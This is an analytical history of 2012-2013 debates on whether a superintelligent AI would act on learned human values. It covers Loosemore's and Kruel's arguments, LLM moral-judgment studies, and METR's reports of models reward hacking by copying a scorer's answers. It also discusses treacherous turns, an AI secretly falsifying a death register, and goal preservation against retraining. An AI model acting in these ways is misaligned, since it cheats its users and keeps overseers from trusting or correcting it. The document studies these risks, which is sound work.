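Muehlhauser generally agreed that such a machine could learn human values, if the request to learn and maximise them made sense. But he replied that "capability does not imply motivation". He said that billions of possible goal systems would lead a superintelligent AI to cause human extinction, and that getting the first such AI to maximise human values would be like making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant.

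Like Salamon's argument about random minds, this is worrying only if builders cannot reliably give a machine a good goal system. To argue that doing so is hard, Muehlhauser used a thought experiment from his paper with Helm.

### The Golem Genie

In one thought experiment, an unstoppably powerful genie appears and says it will return in fifty years. You must then give it a utility function, which it will enforce exactly, throughout the universe and forever. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first coherent one that anyone states. Muehlhauser called it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories follows instructions so exactly that it polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper.

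If you tell the genie to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with the smallest possible minds, each repeating the most pleasurable experience possible. Muehlhauser and Helm had considered what a machine with the genie's powers would do under other moral theories. A machine told to minimise human suffering would painlessly kill everyone. One told to satisfy human desires might rewire people to want only to lie quietly on the ground. A rule against harming humans would need exact definitions of "harm" and "human", which nobody has.

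Hibbard answered that pleasure was not an accurate summary of human values and that nobody could write an accurate one. He compared values to language. Linguists had spent generations formulating rules, but programs based on those rules worked worse than programs that learned statistical patterns from large amounts of real language. He expected machines to learn values similarly, from people's behaviour instead of from a list.

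Muehlhauser agreed that any written summary would be inaccurate. But somebody would also have to turn the instruction "learn human values and maximise their satisfaction" into a utility function, and on 1 May he explained why he thought this was so hard. He asked whether "human" included infants, people with severe brain injuries, people with heavily enhanced minds, and minds copied onto a computer. "Values" might mean signals in the brain's reward system or what people would want after careful thought. Another problem was how to combine different people's preferences. Muehlhauser said he did not know what he himself meant by these terms, so he could hardly define them for a machine.

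The comparison with language answers this fairly well. Nobody had to define "grammatical" before programs could learn to write grammatical sentences, and a machine might learn what "human" means from ordinary use, without a definition. The comparison helps less with cases that ordinary use has never covered. Yudkowsky had made this point in 2008 with the example of Terri Schiavo, a brain-damaged woman whose life support was the subject of a long legal dispute. A machine could not learn from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece whether switching off her life support was murder, because nobody there was on life support. A superintelligent machine would create many new situations of this kind.

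The genie also makes the task harder by allowing only one attempt and no corrections, so it fits a hard takeoff better than it fits the gradual progress Goertzel expected.

### Two machines with the same knowledge

Suppose two equally intelligent machines run a city's hospitals, and both have the same accurate model of what the city's people would approve of. Each considers two ways to shorten the waiting lists. Plan A is to turn away everyone over seventy, and plan B is to hire more nurses and open at weekends.

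| Plan | Score on the built-in objective (shorter lists) | Predicted human approval |
|---|---|---|
| A: turn away everyone over seventy | 10 | −100 |
| B: hire nurses and open at weekends | 6 | +50 |

The machine that ranks the plans by the built-in objective picks A despite its estimate of −100, much as the happiness machine would set up its drip. The one that ranks them by predicted approval picks B. More intelligence might make the first machine's estimate more precise, but it would still pick A.

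However, while the city could still switch it off, the first machine might choose B to keep its chance of shortening the lists later, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

Muehlhauser's slogan describes the machine that picks A very well, but Hibbard never proposed building that machine. He wanted the objective to include the model of human values, as it does for the machine that picks B. The slogan therefore does not refute his proposal, but a machine's ability to learn human values is not enough to show that the proposal would work. A LessWrong reader thought the two men had been talking past each other. The reader considered Hibbard entirely correct that the machine could learn human values, and thought the hard part was motivating it to maximise them.

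It is hard to decide how to put the model inside the objective, because a machine can change what people approve of. Suppose plan C is to drug the water supply so that people approve of everything. Its predicted approval is +100, so the machine that picked B now picks C. The prediction is accurate, since people who had taken the drug would approve.

Hibbard admitted in September 2012, two months after the dialogue ended, that his own proposal had this defect. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he wrote that the AI would modify humans to make it easier to give them "long-term life satisfaction", the goal he had proposed in a later version of the idea. He considered the smiley-face argument moot after this admission and said that a newer paper of his replaced the idea, though he still thought the argument was mistaken. His view is defensible as a reply to the point about tiny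 pictures, but the error he admitted is close to Yudkowsky's objection about the drug and the permanent smiles.

One remedy is to score every plan by what people would say about it now, before the machine has done anything to them. Plan C would then score very badly. But people also change for good reasons, for example when they learn to read or give up a prejudice, and a machine that relied only on their present opinions could obstruct changes they would later be glad of. Muehlhauser and Helm favoured an approach like Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which allows for moral progress, but someone has to decide which changes count as progress.

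### Would the machine at least avoid extinction?

Hibbard did not think the builders had to solve all this perfectly. He accepted that people's preferences are often inconsistent, that experience and propaganda change them, and that different people want different things. But he argued that every reasonable person thinks human extinction would be about the worst thing that could happen, so the machine's utility function would give it the lowest possible value under a broad range of solutions to the technical problems. The machine would therefore not take people apart for their atoms.

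This is a good argument, because people can agree about extinction while disagreeing about nearly everything else. If everyone scores extinction below some other future, extinction ranks lower whether the machine adds up the scores, takes the median or takes the lowest. Hibbard asked Muehlhauser whether he agreed and, if so, why he still thought extinction was highly probable.

Muehlhauser replied on 10 June that he thought the claim was false, because most people believe that some fates are worse than death, so extinction would not get the lowest value. Hibbard answered that people usually prefer death only when they are suffering and see no other way out, and that a powerful AI could offer them one. He changed "maximally negative" to "nearly maximal", and Muehlhauser accepted the change.

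The correction looks small, but it can matter to a machine that maximises expected utility. Suppose extinction scores −100, a good future +50 and endless torture −1,000. If the machine can either cause extinction for certain or let history continue with a probability *p* of torture, continuing is worth

50(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 50 − 1,050*p*.

This falls below −100 when *p* is above about 0.14, and the machine then chooses extinction. The numbers are invented, and some people might agree with the machine. But a machine that considers extinction very bad could still cause extinction to avoid something worse.

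Muehlhauser also pointed out that some people would prefer a painless extinction to the present state of the world. He mentioned the philosopher David Benatar's book *Better Never to Have Been* and negative utilitarians, who want above all to minimise suffering. Hibbard replied that Benatar's view did not accurately express human values, because natural selection had made people want to survive, reproduce, and understand and control their surroundings. This confused Muehlhauser, who asked whether Hibbard meant only basic drives or also the conclusions people reach through philosophical reflection.

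A few people who share Benatar's view would not outweigh everyone else, so Hibbard's conclusion could survive this objection. The objection may be harder for the Institute to answer. If the machine acts on what people would want after long reflection, somebody has to show that reflection would not lead many of them to agree with Benatar. But Hibbard did not plan to use people's existing preferences unchanged. Some groups want other groups dead or subjugated, and he thought removing such wishes might require "semantic surgery" on the values that went into the machine. Designers who remove wishes are making moral decisions themselves, as well as having the machine learn from people.

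Muehlhauser's remaining objection was that a utility function could clearly give extinction a terrible score and still leave it unclear what a human is. He said that a superintelligent machine would follow the exact wording. As an example of unintended consequences, he cited *With Folded Hands*, a story about machines directed to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. Hibbard answered that the story was not about extinction, and that its directive was not a serious attempt to combine people's values, because people value liberty. He agreed that a poorly specified utility function would be dangerous, and asked how narrow the target was if the only aim was to avoid extinction.

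By then Hibbard had also withdrawn the word "broad" and meant only that some range of solutions would be adequate. This was a large concession, because the argument was reassuring only if the range was broad enough for humanity to survive fairly serious mistakes by the builders. The Institute could easily agree that some adequate solutions existed, since it was trying to find one. Neither man estimated how wide the range was.

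Muehlhauser's last message listed futures that people would survive but hate. An AI might keep them in a zoo, or give them everything they wanted except novelty, so that tiny digital minds replayed the most amazing experience until the Sun exploded. Hibbard's argument does not rule out these futures, because people do not agree about them in advance as they do about extinction. But if the builders had tried to base the machine's goal on human preferences, his argument does answer the claim he set out to dispute, Muehlhauser and Salamon's statement that the default outcome of advanced AI was human extinction.

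### Whose values the machine would learn

Hibbard was more afraid of a machine that worked as intended but served only its owner. Suppose the hospital machine ranks plans by the approval of the hospitals' owner instead of the whole city. If the owner would be delighted with plan A, the machine picks it, with no mistake or misunderstanding involved. Hibbard called this the political problem, and thought it harder than the technical problem of getting a machine to learn and serve human values at all.

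He complained that AI experts often played down the risks in public because the only risk they considered was machines escaping human control, which they did not take seriously. He wanted more of them to talk about AI that let a small group dominate everyone else, and he hoped for a political movement like those for civil rights and arms control. Muehlhauser said that he was very worried about AI that served only a few, but just as worried about well-meaning builders who did not take unintended consequences seriously enough. He also doubted that the public could make wise decisions about such a complicated subject.

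Some LessWrong readers thought Hibbard's fear was exaggerated. One argued that people would refuse to fund or work on an openly unfair AI project, and that even if an exclusive club did build its own AI, its members would care a little about everyone else. If the AI spent 0.001 per cent of its resources on what the rest of humanity wanted, the reader calculated, the outcome would be only 100,000 times worse than with a Friendly AI. The reader considered this negligible compared with the difference between a Friendly AI and an unfriendly one.

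Another reader suggested testing the claim about fairness by replacing "AI project" with "company". That is a good reply, since people often work for companies that mainly benefit their owners. The calculation also assumes the AI will control so much that 0.001 per cent is plenty for everyone, and that no member of the club wishes anyone harm. Hibbard had already pointed out that some groups want to harm others.

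### Utility functions based on a learned model

Hibbard's method for including a model in the objective came from *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which was still under review when the dialogue started. He had long defended reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to get as much reward as possible, but by 2012 he agreed that defining the goal as a reward signal sent to the agent was dangerous. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had described wireheading mathematically using a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. An agent whose only goal is to observe high rewards will use it.

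Hibbard noticed that people can avoid this. When his dogs were out of sight and he could not hear them, he believed that they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged that they were reasonably happy. His judgment came from his model of the world and not from anything he could see at that moment. He proposed that an agent should work in a similar way:

1. During a training period, the agent acts and observes, and looks for the program that best explains its history *h*. This is the program *q* with the highest value of P(*h* | *q*) × 2^(−|*q*|), where |*q*| is the program's length, so shorter explanations have an advantage.
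2. The designers supply a description of what they care about, such as "John Smith is healthy". The agent finds the parts of its model that match "John Smith" and "healthy".
3. The agent calculates the utility of its history as *u*(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*(*h*, *z*), where each *z* is a possible history of the model's hidden states. If the agent is 80 per cent sure that John Smith is healthy, and his health is worth 1, the utility is 0.8.

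One of his two examples has a switch that the agent can observe. The agent gets a point each time it correctly predicts the switch's next position. It can do this for certain on three steps out of four, and on the fourth the switch takes a random position, so its average score is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × ½ = 0.875. The agent can also replace what it sees with anything it likes. It keeps watching the real switch because its score depends on the switch in its model, not on what it sees. If it stopped watching, it could only guess, and its average would fall to 0.5. If its score depended on what it saw, it could make every prediction look right by changing what it saw.

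Hibbard acknowledged that he had given two examples but no general proof. The method would make the hospital machine less likely to invent reports of satisfied patients, but it would not stop plan C, because people who had taken the drug really would approve, and an accurate model would reflect that.

The hardest step is for the agent to match the designers' description to its model. Hibbard assumed that algorithms for this would exist and left out the details. They would have to find whatever in the model corresponds to "human approval", which raises Yudkowsky's question about smiles and smileys in a new form. Hibbard also proved that, under certain assumptions, the agent would preserve its utility function, so it would keep even a bad description. But he expected the agent to continue learning, so it could at least correct a bad match between a good description and its model.

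### How well language models predict moral judgments

In 2012 Hibbard predicted that machines would learn what people value. Researchers can now test part of this prediction on large language models, which learn statistically from human writing. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier study found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's ratings.

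*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 75 model configurations with human preferences in the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger models tended to be closer to human preferences, with the distance falling roughly in proportion to *S*^(−0.10), where *S* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. A model ten times as large would be about 21 per cent closer. Size explained only about half of the variation, but the trend supports Hibbard's belief that more capable systems would learn human values better without anyone writing them down.

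Schröder and colleagues suspected that the correlation of 0.95 partly reflected how familiar the scenarios were. They reworded 30 of them slightly, in ways that greatly changed the meaning. In one, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". People's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, but that of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, barely changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. The model also gave a strongly negative rating to closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito. Larger and newer models would probably avoid many of these mistakes, but the results show that a high correlation on familiar cases is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones.

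A model can also agree with people's moral ratings but reach its own differently. In *Value Entanglement* (2026), three models' moral ratings correlated with people's at 0.91 to 0.98. But when the researchers asked models about economic value, several gave higher figures to things they rated as more moral. The correlation between the models' moral ratings and economic figures was 0.73 for Qwen2.5 7B, one of the three, and 0.46 for GPT-5.4 nano, although human moral ratings of the same sentences barely correlated with actual economic value. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) reports that, in cases about whistleblowing, models can judge a person much as people do while attributing different motives to that person. Such a model could disagree with people in a new case where the motive matters more.

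Other results concern whose judgments the models predict. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) found that one Gemma model's judgments had strong positive correlations with local moral views in many countries, while some large Llama models had near-zero or negative correlations. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) criticises an earlier comparison for using a strict majority vote to decide the right answers. That comparison had concluded that language models were better than people at identifying moral values, but the vote left out the more ambiguous cases, which a machine that served everyone would also have to deal with.

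These studies all test what models can predict or judge, and a model that predicts people's judgments well does not necessarily act on them. After training on flawed code, a version of GPT-4o said that AIs should enslave humans, though it could presumably still predict that people would object to slavery.

The studies are also relevant to a machine that does use such predictions as its objective. A model that makes a few mistakes can still be useful for rating a psychologist's scenarios, but a machine that searches thousands of plans for the one with the highest predicted approval will tend to find plans whose approval the model overestimates. GPT-4o-mini gave 3.81 to someone who always pays off debts before buying food for their children, and 3.78 to someone who drives an hour out of their way to pick up a friend whose car has broken down. People gave these −0.32 and 3.14. A machine that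 used the model's ratings as its objective would choose the first action over the second because of the 0.03 difference. Hibbard's plan for a machine to keep relearning what people value would help, as long as the machine asked people before it acted.

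## Whether a machine clever enough to be dangerous could misread its instructions

Hibbard accepted that designers would have to build a machine to act on what it learned about human values. Loosemore thought a machine that learned about human values and ignored what it learned would be too muddled to threaten anyone. He argued this in *The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence*, which IEET published in late 2012, soon after Marcus's *New Yorker* article that November.

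Marcus wrote mainly about driverless cars and robot soldiers, and mentioned the machine that puts everyone on a dopamine drip only in passing. He then linked to a Singularity Institute paper, as the LessWrong post *[LINK] “Moral Machines” article in the New Yorker links to SI paper* pointed out, so Loosemore had some reason to treat the drip as the Institute's own scenario. In his 2014 paper, Loosemore quoted a similar scenario from the Institute's list of frequently asked questions, in which a superintelligence programmed to maximise happiness finds it easier to rewire people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build a utopia that suits them as they are. He wrote that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, yet Muehlhauser was calling a machine that proposed it superintelligent.

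### The argument, step by step

The 2012 essay argued that a machine unable to tell "maximize human pleasure" from putting everyone on a drip would be just as confused about everything else. It would not know that a million amps would fry its circuits, or which end of a weapon to point at its enemy. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A machine can threaten humanity only if it understands the world superbly, people included.
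2. A machine with that understanding knows that people who ask for happiness do not mean the drip, and that they would beg it to stop.
3. In the scenario, the machine goes ahead with the drip anyway.
4. Going ahead is a gross error of reasoning, because the plan contradicts nearly everything the machine knows about happiness.
5. A machine that reasons this badly about happiness will reason badly about other things too.
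6. So it would have failed long before it could overpower anyone.

Loosemore later complained that people had mistaken this for a cruder argument, that a machine too stupid to understand "be friendly" is too stupid to be dangerous. He was arguing that the scenario requires a machine that behaves foolishly when it thinks about happiness but brilliantly when people try to switch it off. He thought that anyone who believed in such a machine should explain why the fault wouldn't affect the rest of its thinking.

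The question is reasonable. Much literature is about people who are unsure whether they want to be happy, or who want less happiness than they could have. A machine that could not understand any of it would probably also misjudge generals, shareholders and voters. But this matters only if the machine that sets up the drip has failed to understand something, as the fourth step asserts.

### A machine that reads and a machine that counts

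Suppose a transport ministry wants fewer road deaths, and it has a choice of two machines.

The first machine receives the sentence "reduce road deaths" and interprets it with the same understanding it uses for newspapers, contracts and jokes. It then pursues what it thinks the ministry wants. Loosemore's argument works well for this machine. If it decided that falsified death records would satisfy the ministry, it would be wrong about the ministry, and it would very likely make similar mistakes about judges and suppliers, which somebody would notice.

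The engineers began building the second machine years earlier, before it could read. They designed it to choose whatever plan most lowers the number of deaths coded as road accidents in the national register, and that criterion is fixed. It has since learned to read, and it now understands the ministry as well as the first machine does. It finds that it can break into the register and change the codes, and it correctly predicts that the minister would be furious. The prediction helps it avoid suspicion, because it can make the changes gradually and leave enough entries in place.

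Like the hospital machine that turned away everyone over seventy, the second machine has no false beliefs. It knows what people want but ranks its plans by something else. So the fourth step fails, and the fifth doesn't apply because there is no error to spread. The machine's goal is misread in that it follows the formula its designers supplied and not what they meant, but the designers did the misreading when they chose the formula.

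Muehlhauser made this point by saying that capability does not imply motivation, and the LessWrong contributor Rob Bensinger made it in 2013 when he wrote of a genie that knows but doesn't care. Another LessWrong reader said Loosemore seemed to expect an AI to find a function in itself called "programmersSatisfied", see that maximising it would not satisfy the programmers, and object. The reader thought the AI would more likely ignore the label, or be grateful to the programmers for telling it exactly what satisfied them.

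Loosemore tried to remove the ambiguity by restating his case. In his scenario, an AI tells its programmers, in words, the class of results it aims to produce, and they check its goal code and agree that it matches. Later, the code recommends an action that violates every feature of that class. He thought any sensible goal code would compare proposed actions with the verbal description, and that the code would be defective if the two did not match.

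A reader replied that in this case the AI's goal had never been the one it described. Perhaps the AI had oversimplified or lied when it described the goal, and the real code was too complicated for the programmers to check. Its behaviour would then be coherent, and terrifying. Loosemore answered that he had to take the scenario as others had set it. According to him, Muehlhauser had told a radio audience about a superintelligence that sincerely thought it was making people happy when it put them on the drip. If Muehlhauser did say that, Loosemore had a good reply to him, because a machine that sincerely believes people were asking for the drip has a false and rather stupid belief.

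Another reader doubted that the comparison with the verbal description would work, because spotting the inconsistencies that matter takes human judgement. A strict check would shut the machine down whenever it tried anything new, and a lenient one would let some bad plans through. This is a real engineering difficulty, but shutting down too often is the less serious failure, since people could live with it while they improved the check.

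A machine that interprets its instructions still needs something to make it act on its interpretation of the ministry's sentence. An instruction saying "act on your interpretation of instructions" would not do this, since a machine that did not already act on instructions would not act on that one either. The engineers have to build this part themselves, and they could get it wrong. Loosemore's proposal is still attractive because this is a much smaller job than writing out everything people value.

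### Many weak constraints

In the 2014 paper, Loosemore blamed the disaster scenarios on a type of design he called Canonical Logical AI. Such a system stores its knowledge as symbols, each standing for an identifiable thing, and combines them into statements with some degree of truth. Its goals are also statements of this kind, and it ranks states of the world with an expected utility function. The machine with the register of deaths has a similar kind of goal.

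Loosemore's alternative was a swarm relaxation system, which is what he had in mind when he talked about self-correction. Its elements may mean nothing individually. Each has some activity of its own, and they keep adjusting to one another to satisfy as many of the weak constraints between them as possible. A constraint is weak if the system can override it when enough others conflict with it. Loosemore expected the same process to handle both thinking and goals, so that a great deal of context would affect every decision.

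To see why this might help, suppose a plan gets a score from 1,001 constraints. One of them concerns how much pleasure people feel, and the drip satisfies it so well that it earns 5 points. The other thousand are small things the system has learned about good lives, such as that people like to choose what they do and to see their friends. The drip violates 600 of these, at a cost of 0.1 points each, and leaves the rest alone. Its total is

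5 − 600 × 0.1 = −55,

so the system rejects it. Even if the designers had got 500 of the 600 wrong, and those constraints counted for nothing, the total would still be −5. A designer who wrote down only the constraint about pleasure would get the drip.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the idea's strength and a limit to it. A utility function could add up the same 1,001 terms, so most of the protection comes from having many different considerations, whatever the architecture. The protection is also weaker if the errors are correlated. If the system had learned all thousand constraints from what people say about their lives, a plan that changed what people say, such as drugging the water supply, could satisfy them all.

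Loosemore pointed out that nobody had built a Canonical Logical AI with anything like human intelligence, whereas the world's population of about seven billion people were all swarm relaxation systems. People are good evidence that such a system can be intelligent but poor evidence that it is safe, because many have understood exactly what others wanted and hurt them anyway. A torturer, for example, needs to know what his victim fears, and nobody would say that his reasoning had broken down.

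A commenter on the forum version of Loosemore's paper pointed out that the drip and the jars were only illustrations. Designers could presumably guard against any disaster somebody had thought of, but the commenter worried that there would be many others. Loosemore replied that every scenario so far had involved an AI that could not apply a large body of context to its plans, and he challenged the Institute to find one that would still happen with an AI that could. The torturer seems to meet that challenge, because he has all the context he could need and his constraints still give too little weight to other people's pain.

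### Whether the machine has to think itself infallible

Loosemore had another argument, meant to apply to the logical design itself. He said the scenarios relied on a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", by which the machine never questions a conclusion it has reached. But a superintelligent machine, he argued, would know that it is fallible, because it has to cut its searches short, its probabilities may be wrong, and many of its abstract concepts have imprecise boundaries. He imagined the programmers telling it that the drip plan came from a design error. The scenario makes sense, he wrote, only if the machine replies "I don't care". In his view, this would create a fundamental contradiction in the system.

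He concluded that the machine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself as a swarm relaxation system, so even the worst-designed logical AI would never become dangerous. The later forum version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, was more cautious, predicting that the machine would make itself less unstable and "(probably) safer".

*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a forum reply named after one of the paper's headings, agreed that the doctrine was crazy but denied that Yudkowsky or Muehlhauser believed it. According to the reply, Yudkowsky expected the machine to listen to the protests, update its beliefs and go ahead anyway, for reasons unrelated to certainty.

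A little probability theory makes this clearer. Let W be the claim that the drip will work, meaning that it will keep people's pleasure high for as long as they live. The machine is fallible and knows it, so it gives W a probability of 0.9. Then the programmers protest that this is not what they meant. They would almost certainly protest whether or not the drip worked, say with probability 0.99 in either case. So

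P(W | protest) = (0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.9.

The machine has fully accounted for the protest and still rates the plan as it did before. If the programmers had told it that the pumps tend to leak, W would have become less probable, and the machine would have checked the pumps. It can doubt its own reasoning as much as Loosemore wants and still carry out the plan.

A reader suggested that Loosemore was really objecting to "goal infallibility", meaning that the machine can doubt any of its beliefs but cannot discover that its goal is mistaken, because it has nothing to compare the goal with. This describes the scenario better and suggests what a designer might change. If the machine's goal were to find out what people want and give it to them, their protest would be strong evidence that they did not want the drip. Loosemore is right that this machine would stop. But logical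 consistency would not give another machine that goal. A machine whose goal was pleasure would refuse the redesign, for the same reason that the Mickey Mouse machine kept its goal.

The same difference explains an exchange about code that would make an AI check its goals. In a 2011 paper that Loosemore quoted, Yudkowsky said it would be an extremely good idea for an AI to compare its goals with what its programmers intended, but warned that the AI might then rewire the programmers' brains so that they approved. Loosemore asked why an AI that was supposed to check with its programmers before acting would rewire their brains without checking first.

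Yudkowsky and Loosemore were each right about a different check. Yudkowsky's example was a preference for maximising the programmers' satisfaction with the code, and rewiring the programmers would maximise that satisfaction. Loosemore meant a rule that the machine must get approval before it does anything. Under that rule it would have to ask before rewiring anyone, and the programmers would refuse. The rule is safer than the preference, but it has to cover everything the machine does, including how it words its questions, because a machine free to say anything before asking for approval could persuade people to agree to things they would otherwise refuse.

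### Kruel's version and the promise of early correction

Kruel, who conducted the email interviews, defended a similar argument on LessWrong. He argued that "make people happy" is a problem about the real world, and that some answers to it are wrong. He thought an AI that took the protein-folding problem to be about folding protein food bars could not take over the world, and neither could one that took making people happy to mean putting them on a drip.

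The food bars are a good example of a mistake that would cripple a machine, but they differ from the drip because an AI that folds food bars has misunderstood the question. A closer parallel would be an AI that researchers reward for matching a file of known protein shapes, and that finds out how to open the file. It might do this even while understanding proteins better than anyone alive.

Kruel also had a longer argument that does not depend on the example. He argued that a machine would have to get many difficult things right to overpower humanity, and that human engineers would have to build these abilities on purpose, because unintended consequences are mostly chaotic and rarely produce competent behaviour. He doubted that engineers who succeeded at all this would fail only at making the machine do what they wanted. He concluded that nearly all dangerous AIs would be ones that malicious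 people had deliberately made dangerous. He did not dispute the orthogonality thesis, and he worried that people might slowly come to depend on subtly flawed systems.

Bensinger replied that a machine can fail in some respects without failing in all of them. He thought it was relatively easy to get an AI to care about something but hard to get it to care about the right thing. He also thought a small error was much more likely to spoil an AI's friendliness than its intelligence.

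Another commenter cited a phone's autocorrect, which had supposedly changed "meditating" to "masturbating", as evidence that no existing program cares what its user means. Kruel asked how an AI that made mistakes like that could ever become powerful. Bensinger answered that the change was a mistake only by the standard of what the user meant. A machine whose final goal was to produce whatever that autocorrect produces would have no reason to improve it, however intelligent the machine became. It would still have good reason to correct a false belief about electricity, since false beliefs get in the way of almost any goal.

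Kruel then argued that each generation of software had been better than the last at understanding what people mean and at doing it. He asked his opponents when a later generation would become superb at understanding what people mean but catastrophically worse at doing it. He guessed they would answer that there would be a sudden jump from narrow programs to a "seed AI" that rapidly improved itself, and he said that if he believed this, he would fully agree with them about the risk. He did not believe it, so their dispute, like Goertzel's, depended on whether a hard takeoff would happen.

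The gradual alternative gives people time to correct a machine, and a LessWrong reader described how. If you asked an AI to knit you a sweater and it knitted the smallest possible one to save yarn, you would complain, and its makers would retrain it or scrap it. By the time anyone asked such a machine to make humanity happy, it would have spent its whole development learning to work out what people want. If it still took instructions too literally, it would be barely fit for clerical work. Instead, it would show you the plans before it built you a house, and it would ask what you meant by "happy".

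Yudkowsky's answer to this reader is the most important reply from the Institute's own staff in these threads. He agreed that the young machine would ask for clarification, but he thought it might be learning to avoid whatever made its trainers type "Bad AI!". While weak, it could do that only by finding out what people wanted; once powerful enough, it could stop them from typing. As with Bostrom's treacherous turn, the trainers could not tell beforehand which goal it had learned. In a separate comment, he worried about designs that seem to work while they are below human level, especially when their makers are not alarmed at having to correct them occasionally.

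The reader's good answer was that Yudkowsky was describing something like AIXI, which considers every possibility, while a realistic learner would get stuck in its early habits. If it first came to think of its reward as doing what people want, it would judge the idea of seizing the reward by that standard and reject it, much as most people reject the drip. Another commenter gave the example of a robot that gets a reward whenever it writes a prime number on a blackboard. The robot learns a model in which chalk marks are valuable. Pressing its own reward button puts no primes on the board, so by that model the button is worthless. Someone objected that if the robot kept learning and discovered the button, it would learn to press it. So a lot depends on whether the robot finds the button before its habits have set. If it doesn't, the argument for goal preservation favours the critics, since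 the robot would have a reason to protect its harmless goal from further training.

Correction also has to find the faults in time. One reader described a robot whose job is to fetch a banana from some guards as quickly as possible. With few abilities, it persuades the guards to hand the banana over, or pays them for it. If someone gives it a plasma cannon, it shoots them. The fault was there from the start, but the robot's makers could have tested it for years without seeing it behave badly. Early correction is therefore a strong protection against a machine whose fault shows early, such as one that knits tiny sweaters, but a weak one when the machine's goal does no harm until it becomes more capable.

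### Models that know they are cheating

In 2013 there was no known example of a machine that understood an instruction well and knowingly did something else. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, described several in June 2025, in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing the task. In one test, OpenAI's model o3 was asked to write a faster version of a program. It searched the running test code for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already worked out, and submitted that as its own.

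METR also asked the models about this kind of behaviour, and they disavowed it and showed that they knew the user did not intend it. So the cheating did not come from a failure to understand the task, and finding the scorer's answer takes considerable programming skill. This is strong evidence against the fourth and fifth steps of Loosemore's argument as a general rule. A system can know what people want, act against it, and remain very competent. It is less clear whether the models were considering the user's intentions while they worked. A model that answers correctly when asked about those intentions may not have been, as people sometimes admit at once to something they had avoided thinking about.

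The cheating fits the machine with the register of deaths fairly well, since developers train such models partly on tasks scored by a program that rewards whatever passes its tests. But language models also resemble the machine that reads, because they take instructions in ordinary language and usually follow their sense. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and is then trained partly on its own judgements of which answers follow those principles better. A LessWrong commenter later cited this as proof that engineers can use a machine's understanding of ethics to shape its motives, without any ghost inside it. The method counts in Loosemore's favour, since it is roughly what he had said a sensible designer would do, although how far the principles affect the model's behaviour still depends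 on the training.

METR's tests supported Kruel's prediction that faults would become visible early. The models did not hide their cheating cleverly, and some of their scores were implausibly high. There is less support so far for the second half of his argument, that people would then correct the faults. In June 2026, a year after the problem became known, GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, still cheated enough that METR's estimates of how long a task it could complete depended on how METR scored the attempts in which it cheated.

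This evidence doesn't show whether a superintelligent machine would behave in the same way. The models cheated on programming tasks, which is very different from pursuing a goal for years against human opposition. Better training might make a more capable system more faithful to what people mean, but it might also make cheating harder to detect. METR could catch models that cheated when they were likely to be found out. It would have missed a model that understood its examiners better and cheated only when it was unlikely to be caught.

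## What AI researchers answered in the email interviews

Goertzel, Wang, Hibbard and Loosemore had all read enough of the Institute's case to argue with it. Kruel wanted to know what other researchers thought, including some who had never heard of the Institute. When he began emailing them in 2011, he said he wanted to estimate academic awareness of AI risk and to raise it, in the hope that anyone who later stumbled on a dangerous advance would think twice. One professor replied that the subject was important and that he would now research it.

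His email, which LessWrong reproduces with the final questions, said that he was not a journalist, had no formal academic position, and was doing an informal interview for a community blog. He had no fixed rule for choosing whom to ask. He wrote to highly cited people, people listed on Wikipedia, people he found by searching for terms such as "reinforcement learning", and people readers suggested. He thought this showed he was not picking convenient experts, since anyone could propose a name and he posted every answer he was allowed to.

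The experts could choose whether to answer, so those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject or unusually irritated by it. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, was the first person Kruel wrote to, and he never replied. One instalment of the interviews has answers from three named researchers and short notes from eleven anonymous ones, most of whom declined. One wrote that he was a roboticist, not a futurist, and another that speculating about AI was a waste of time.

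### How the questions changed

Kruel at first asked when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of "roughly human-level machine intelligence". Several researchers objected to the phrase. Pat Hayes, who had worked on knowledge representation for decades, replied that intelligence, unlike sea level, cannot be measured on a single scale. William Uther pointed out that robots could already drive cars about as well as people but could not clean up a child's messy bedroom. Nils Nilsson of Stanford, one of the field's founders, used his own definition and gave dates for when AI would do around 80 per cent of human jobs at least as well as people.

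LessWrong readers suggested naming particular abilities in the question. Kruel changed it to ask about AI "roughly as good as humans" at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and later added "or better, perhaps unevenly", so that respondents would not imagine a machine matching people at everything at once. One reader thought the answers improved a lot after Kruel dropped "human-level".

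He also changed a question about how important it was to make AI "provably friendly" before building one that could radically modify itself. A reader doubted that researchers would know what this meant, and said he didn't know himself after reading a number of posts about it. He replaced it with a question about how important it was to research the risks first.

Some readers remained unhappy. One worried that the questions made Kruel seem uninformed and would leave researchers less willing to listen to serious arguments about AI risk. The edit history of the series' LessWrong wiki page shows that someone added a description of it as "unreflective, poorly thought-out", which a later edit removed. On an old discussion page preserved with *Interview Series on Risks from AI*, Kruel replied that he had twice asked readers to refine the questions and had changed them both times. He also called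 the questions neutral, but the one about extinction was not.

### "Not provably non-dangerous"

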